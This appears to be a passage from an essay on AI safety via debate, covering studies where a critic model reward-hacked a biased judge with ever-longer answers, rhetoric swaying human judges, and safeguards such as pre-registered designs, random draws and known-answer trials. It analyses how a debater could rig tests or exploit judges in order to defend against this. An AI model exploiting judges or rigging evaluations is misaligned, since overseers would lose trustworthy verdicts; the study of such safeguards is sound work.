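*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies a critic whose incentives are closer to the opponent's. It trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes accepting the solution, and the critic's was the share rejecting it. The critic was therefore rewarded even when the judge rejected a correct solution.

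In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long texts. A judge with this bias accepts false objections nearly as often as true ones, so its developers learn little more from its verdict than that the critic objected.

With limits of up to 150 words, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the correct answers for much longer than in training without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. A critic rewarded for winning can therefore do more good than harm, as long as the rules stop it from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

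The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default result without such limits. They point out that a word limit can keep the critic from making a detailed or nuanced argument. This may be a greater problem for experiments than for maths, since an opponent may need more than 150 words to explain why a small model is a poor substitute for a large one.

A reply from the solver helped in some cases. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. The May study found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because its critics were free to agree and so raised few false objections to rebut. A proposer with a sound design needs to reply more when the opponent always objects.

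*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The two studies used different models and problems, so the word limit may not be the only reason their results differed.

### When human judges face rhetoric

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested some of them in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters described the case, made their arguments and answered each other, but could not invent evidence.

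The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four rhetorical devices:

- anchoring, which uses early information to colour later judgements
- logical fallacies
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length.

Each device appeared sometimes on the side accusing the culprit and sometimes on the side accusing the innocent suspect, so that its effect could be separated from the effect of being right. There were 68 debates in all, including four unaltered ones for comparison.

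The analysis included 369 participants, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The devices shifted their judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The facts of each story were the same whichever side used the device.

In the example with 1,000 designs, if rhetoric raised the judge's acceptance of false objections by this much, from 25% to 33.6%, the judge would reject 235 sound designs instead of 175. Almost half of all rejected designs would then be sound. The proposer could also use rhetoric to make the judge dismiss true objections. If acceptance of those fell from 80% to 71.4%, the judge would accept 86 flawed designs instead of 60.

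Several features of the study may make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the device and moved none away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opposing debater could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, which might properly persuade someone.

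The evidence also comes from only four stories. Each device moved judgements 7 to 11 points in the expected direction, but none of the individual effects was statistically significant, so the study does not show which devices work. On the other hand, the researchers based their devices on general descriptions of human biases. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could learn what persuades a particular judge, and might find something more effective than jargon or length.

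## Settling the design before the experiment is run

The fifth premise is that the opponent objects, and the judge acts on the objection, before the experiment is run and without using an unacceptable amount of time and resources. A debater that waits for the result can choose an objection to suit it. In the dispute about whether a training method makes an AI model less deceptive, the agreed rule requires deceptive answers to fall by at least 20%. If they fall by 22%, the opponent can argue that the threshold should have been 25%, and if they fall by 18%, the proposer can argue that 17% would have been enough.

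Knowing the result also affects how people evaluate the design. Nosek and Lakens, in *Registered Reports*, argue that reviewers who know a study's results are likely to let their existing beliefs influence their view of its quality. They suggest calling this CARKing, for "critiquing after the results are known". A judge who expects the training method to fail may look harder for faults in the design after a positive result than after a negative one.

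A deadline for objecting to the design before the experiment is run restrains a superhuman debater less than it restrains a person, because the debater may be able to predict the result and fit its objection to the prediction. The deadline then mainly protects the judge, who has to evaluate the design without knowing which side the result will favour.

### Reviewing studies before their results exist

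Some scientific journals already review a study's design before it is run, and call the resulting papers registered reports. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes the process. Researchers submit a plan, reviewers criticise it, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the study, the reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly.

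Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues cautiously suggest that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, inflated false-alarm rates, or both.

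The comparison cannot show how much early criticism contributed. Researchers choose which format to use, and they may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Nosek and Lakens say that early review made replications easier to undertake, so the registered reports may include more attempts to repeat doubtful findings. A lower share of positive results also doesn't show that the designs were better, since a poor design can miss a real effect. Part of the gap may come from ordinary selective publication, which a trusted runner already prevents.

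Writing down a plan may not be enough. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies with a plan registered in advance to similar studies without one. The registered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. Outside reviewers may therefore matter more than committing to a plan, although the two comparisons used different papers, so they cannot isolate the reviewers' effect.

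*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and no lower for novelty or creativity. However, these researchers may have overlooked the same flaws that reviewers do. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended.

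### Flaws that appear only in the data

If nobody may object after the run, a problem that neither debater foresaw can force the judge to accept results that everyone can see are worthless. For example, the untreated model might deceive in only 1% of its answers. A thousand questions would then produce about ten deceptive answers, and chance alone would produce a drop of one-fifth about three times in ten. Or the grader might refuse to rate a third of the answers.

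Before the experiment, the debaters can agree on conditions that the data must meet whichever side the result favours. Under *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers check after a study whether the data satisfy "outcome-neutral conditions" that they approved earlier. These include quality checks and positive controls, which are cases where a working detection method should find the effect. In the dispute about deception, the debaters might require the untreated model to deceive in at least 10% of its answers and the grader to rate at least 95% of each model's answers. Either debater could ask for the result to be set aside if the data failed one of these conditions, but neither could add a condition after the run.

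Settling the design first helps only with problems that somebody thought of before the experiment. A small pilot can reveal some of the others, as long as the judge leaves its data out of the final result.

### Committing to predictions

The rules could also require each debater to state in advance how likely a positive result is if the claim is true, how likely it is if the claim is false, and what result would make the debater give up its answer.

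In the running example, an opponent that had found the flaw would accept the proposer's 0.9 but dispute its 0.05, and the runner could settle this by trying the test on methods known to be useless. In the dispute about the small model, the opponent would say that deceptive answers will probably not become less common even if the method works on large models. The judge would then learn that the test depends on a doubtful auxiliary assumption, without having to think of it first.

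Predictions help much less when the opponent has missed a confound or a faulty grader. If the opponent also puts the false-alarm rate at 0.05, it has endorsed the design, and the judge will trust the result more. A debater rewarded for winning also has little reason to say honestly what would change its answer. It can promise to concede if deception rises tenfold, knowing that this will not happen.

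Scientists have tried this rule in adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an early example. The paper described the approach as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

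Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about why people make a well-known mistake. Many people who read about Linda, who is outspoken and studied philosophy, judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made the mistake because Linda resembles their picture of a feminist. Hertwig thought that, when the question asked for numbers of people, some readers took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

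Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test a less ambiguous wording, "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that the mistake would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. After the first experiment, each man could propose one more. Hertwig removed "high school teachers", an unrelated item that the students had also been judging. Kahneman then added five unrelated items and asked the students to rank all the items before estimating. The average estimates were as follows.

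| | First experiment (one extra item) | Hertwig's experiment (no extra items) | Kahneman's experiment (five extra items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, the new wording made no difference, as Kahneman had predicted. With the new wording, the mistake disappeared in Hertwig's experiment but came back in Kahneman's. Each man's experiment supported him, although Mellers ran both and nobody reported anything false. The difference came from a list of extra items that Hertwig called superfluous in this kind of experiment. He concluded that a researcher could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing particular items.

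Neither man had expected the result of Hertwig's experiment. Kahneman called it a complete surprise and suggested, in what he admitted was a post hoc explanation, that a single item encourages people to think carefully about the words, while several items encourage them to compare stereotypes. Hertwig thought that the extra items had lowered the estimates for bank tellers, creating a gap. The two men had also agreed that a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", would remove the mistake, but in the first experiment it did not, so a prediction can be wrong even when both opponents agree on it.

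Mellers and colleagues recommend recording in advance how each side would interpret an unwelcome result, and accepting that the first study will be inconclusive. The question became clearer later, when Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). According to the summary on FORRT's replication-tracking page *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, they found the mistake with Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation, and they found no mistake with a second character, James.

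### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium tried the same approach on a much larger scale. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and its supporters expect the most important network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a wide network, including the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, amplifies and broadcasts it. Supporters of both theories helped design the test. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results.

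*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which supporters of the two theories had agreed beforehand on three sets of predictions and on what would count as a failure. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. Teams with no stake in either theory recorded the participants' brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

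| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both regions revealed the kind of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | One burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the image's duration, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
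| Which areas act in synchrony? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for the image, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither prediction |

Both theories had failed on something their supporters considered important. Ferrante and colleagues considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing second burst the most serious challenge to workspace theory. The absence of the second burst was hard to blame on measurement, because the same analysis found a second burst in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

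Each camp offered an explanation. In the discussion published with the results, supporters of integrated information theory said the missing synchrony was quite possibly due to sparse electrodes. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas their prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and objected that the consortium had relaxed the agreed rule for selecting electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues had disclosed the change and reported that a stricter selection gave similar results.

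A defence of workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…'*, emphasises the predictions that succeeded, including a burst of activity when an image appears. It adds that the study used only clearly visible images and so could not test the theory's central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. But the theory's leading supporters had approved that part of the design.

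The explanations were possible partly because the experiment did not test the core of either theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three sets of predictions quite peripheral. Before describing the results, Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that theorists could change their view of which brain areas matter and keep the rest of the theory, the kind of escape the Duhem–Quine thesis describes.

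The agreed rules also had weaknesses. The measure of synchrony was susceptible to noise, and a different measure, which Ferrante and colleagues treat as exploratory, gave results that fitted workspace theory better. A judge would have had to either rely on a poor measure or choose another after seeing the data. Some of the criteria were also lenient. For the predictions about duration, a theory could pass if the expected pattern appeared for any one of three features of the image. If the pattern had an independent 5% chance of appearing by accident for each feature, it would appear for at least one of them 14% of the time.

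Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the study's most important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in monkeys and mice. Scientists can go on experimenting like this, but the judge of a debate has to decide who won. Written predictions help the judge see which side has changed its story, but a judge who follows them strictly will repeat any mistake that both sides made when they wrote them.

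### Letting the opponent add a control or a rival design

The opponent could be allowed to add a condition that tests whether a difference between the existing conditions matters, instead of having to argue that it does. In the earlier example, it could add an untreated model with the same instruction to answer briefly. The judge would then see that the training contributed nothing, without having to understand why the length of an answer matters.

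This rule works best against confounds. The opponent can also use it to reveal a bad auxiliary assumption, by adding a training method already known to work, or a grader's blind spot, by adding a second grader that doesn't share it. But the opponent has to suspect the right problem. If it suspects ten differences, adding one control for each takes ten more conditions, and testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

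The opponent can also abuse the rule by asking for unnecessary controls. If ten such controls each have an independent 5% chance of appearing to discredit a sound result, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. The judge should decide before the run what each control would have to show to discredit the result. An opponent can also rig its own design, and the experiments on Linda show how each side can get a truthful result that supports its case.

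### Drawing choices at random

If the proposer can predict results, the judge can reduce its advantage by waiting until the debaters have finished arguing and then drawing the questions, grader or model at random from a set of acceptable options. Suppose one of eight acceptable graders overlooks misleading omissions. A proposer that benefits from such omissions would choose that grader, but a random draw has only a one in eight chance of selecting it.

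The rule also helps when every available test is sound but the proposer knows the results. In the earlier example with twenty tests, choosing one at random lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.64 to 0.05 and restores the likelihood ratio to 18.

Random choice works better when neither debater controls the options, for example when whoever runs the experiment draws a thousand questions from an archive of real user queries. If the proposer can invent 400 tests that each have a 5% chance of supporting a false claim, about 20 will support it, and the proposer can offer the judge only those 20. Letting the opponent supply half the list may not help, because an equally capable opponent can fill its half with tests that will support its own side, and each side would then have an even chance of winning.

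A random draw cannot remove a flaw that every option shares. If all eight graders overlook omissions, the judge will get a grader that overlooks them. Similarly, drawing the questions at random does not stop an instruction to answer briefly from being a confound, or make a small model a good substitute for a large one.

### Penalising a proposer

The penalty from the earlier example, about 4.9 wins on top of losing the debate, would deter a proposer with a false claim even if the opponent had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw.

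Such a penalty is dangerous when the judge can make mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 25% of false objections, as in the earlier example, and the opponent objects to every design. A proposer with a true claim and a sound test wins 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of the time, but its average penalty is 0.25 × 4.9, or about 1.2 wins. It would do better to offer no experiment and lose. The judge should therefore reserve large penalties for flaws that somebody can prove from the records, such as an undisclosed instruction in a settings file. That would deter some confounds, but it would do little to deter a doubtful auxiliary assumption or a biased grader, because an honest proposer could easily have made the same choice.

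The rules could also make the opponent pay for failed objections. Let G be what the opponent gains if the judge accepts an objection, and s what it loses if the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts 80% of true objections and 25% of false ones, a false objection is unprofitable when

0.25 × G < 0.75 × s, which means that s is more than G/3,

and a true one is profitable when

0.8 × G > 0.2 × s, which means that s is less than 4G.

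Any charge between these limits gives the opponent a reason to object only when it has found a real flaw. This works because the judge can tell true objections from false ones fairly well. If the judge accepted both equally often, no charge could discourage the false ones without also discouraging the true ones.

### Known-answer trials

The judge can also require the design to pass trials where the answer is already known, for example on five training methods known to be useless. A sound design with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 gives no false alarms in five trials with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, while the flawed design, with a rate of 0.6, gives none with probability 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01. Seeing no false alarms therefore multiplies the odds that the design is sound by about 76.

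The trials can deter a proposer from using a flawed design even if nobody finds the flaw. If a false alarm in the trials loses the debate, a proposer with a false claim wins only when the trials produce no false alarm and the real experiment does. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, with the flawed design and 0.77 × 0.05, or about 4%, with the sound one.

The strict rule rejects almost a quarter of sound designs. A judge might tolerate one false alarm, but with five cases this would again give the flawed design a slight advantage over the sound one (5.2% against 4.9%). Running more trials solves the problem.

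| | Sound design passes | Flawed design passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five useless methods, no false alarms allowed | 77% | 1% |
| Five useless methods, one allowed | 98% | 9% |
| Ten useless methods, one allowed | 91% | 0.2% |

A test that never supports any method would pass all these trials, so the judge also needs trials with methods known to work. These would expose the small-model test, which a working method passes only 35.5% of the time. Five working methods would all pass it with probability 0.006, compared with 0.59 for a sound test. Trials with useless methods are better at exposing confounds and graders that make the training look too good.

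Milder flaws are harder to catch. A design with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 gives no false alarms on five useless methods about a third of the time. The judge should also choose the cases after the proposer has committed to the design. A proposer who knows the five cases and can predict the results can search through 200 flawed designs that each have about a 1% chance of passing. If their results are independent, at least one will pass with probability 0.87.

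Trials also cost money. Each may require training another model, so ten trials could make the experiment about eleven times as expensive. Somebody also has to know the correct answer for each trial. The easiest useless method to make is one that does nothing, but it would not expose the flaw in the running example, because that flaw matters only for methods that change the form of the deception. On five do-nothing methods, the flawed design passes 77% of the time, the same rate as the sound design.

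A flaw can also affect only the disputed case. Suppose the disputed method teaches the model to replace lies with misleading omissions, and no method with a known answer does this. The grader then works properly in every trial, however many the judge orders, but fails on the model trained with the disputed method. The judge would be better off without the trials, because they make the result look more trustworthy even though they could not have revealed the flaw.

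A cruder design might include a step that applies only to the disputed model, such as an extra instruction. The runner can prevent this by giving every model a code and testing the disputed model among the others, so that the design cannot single it out by name. Coding does not help with the omissions, though, because the model's own answers trigger the grader's error.

An opponent that suspects the flaw can build a test case to expose it. It could supply 1,000 prepared answers from before an imaginary training method and 1,000 from after it, with the same number of deceptive answers in each set but more omissions in the second. If the test shows a large improvement, the judge has seen it fail and doesn't have to take the opponent's word for the reason. The proposer can still reply that the disputed method doesn't make omissions more common, but the judge can then order a separate check of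 that claim.

### When the debaters cannot agree

Kahneman and Hertwig could agree on a test partly because neither knew how it would come out. In Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations*, Ferguson thinks such projects work best between people who like each other and want to find out whether they are right. But if two debaters trained to win can both predict every result and their payoffs are zero-sum, they will never both accept a test that decides the debate, because one of them would predict its own loss.

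The judge cannot make an experiment depend on both debaters' consent, because any rule for what happens when one refuses will favour one side. If the judge falls back on the prior probability, which is 0.3 for the training method, the opponent can win by refusing every test. If the judge rules against whichever debater refuses, the proposer can offer a rigged test and win when the opponent rightly rejects it. Mellers and colleagues gave an arbiter the power to resolve such disagreements. In a debate the judge would have to do the same, and it is difficult to judge whether an objection is sound.

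A judge who cannot choose between two designs can run both. Suppose the proposer offers the flawed test, the opponent offers a sound one, and the judge takes both to be sound. If only the proposer's test comes out positive, the judge puts the probability that the method works at

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.45.

After a positive result from the flawed test alone, it would have been 0.89. If the two tests' errors were independent, a judge who accepted the claim only when both tests supported it would be right in 922 of 1,000 disputes. With the flawed test alone, the judge was right in 550.

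The gain from running both designs nearly disappears if the opponent is also dishonest and offers a bad test. If the opponent always proposes the small-model test, which only 35.5% of working methods and 10% of useless ones pass, the judge is right in 754 disputes. The judge would be right in 700 by rejecting every claim without an experiment.

When the two results conflict, the judge can look for the difference that caused it, as Kahneman and Hertwig did, and order one more experiment that varies only that difference. If the budget has run out, it may be better to call the question unsettled than to guess. The developers can exclude the unsettled debate from training, since a wrong verdict would reward the wrong debater. When the debate concerns a real decision, such as whether an AI system is safe to release, they can keep the precautions they would take if the answer were unfavourable.

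Allowing a question to be called unsettled also gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to block agreement on a design. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and an unsettled debate 0. A debater with a 20% chance of winning expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 if the experiment goes ahead, so it gains by causing a deadlock. The judge can reduce this incentive by choosing a design whenever the debaters fail to agree, and calling the question unsettled only if the results conflict. A debater could still try to create a conflict by proposing a rigged design, so both designs should pass known-answer trials first.
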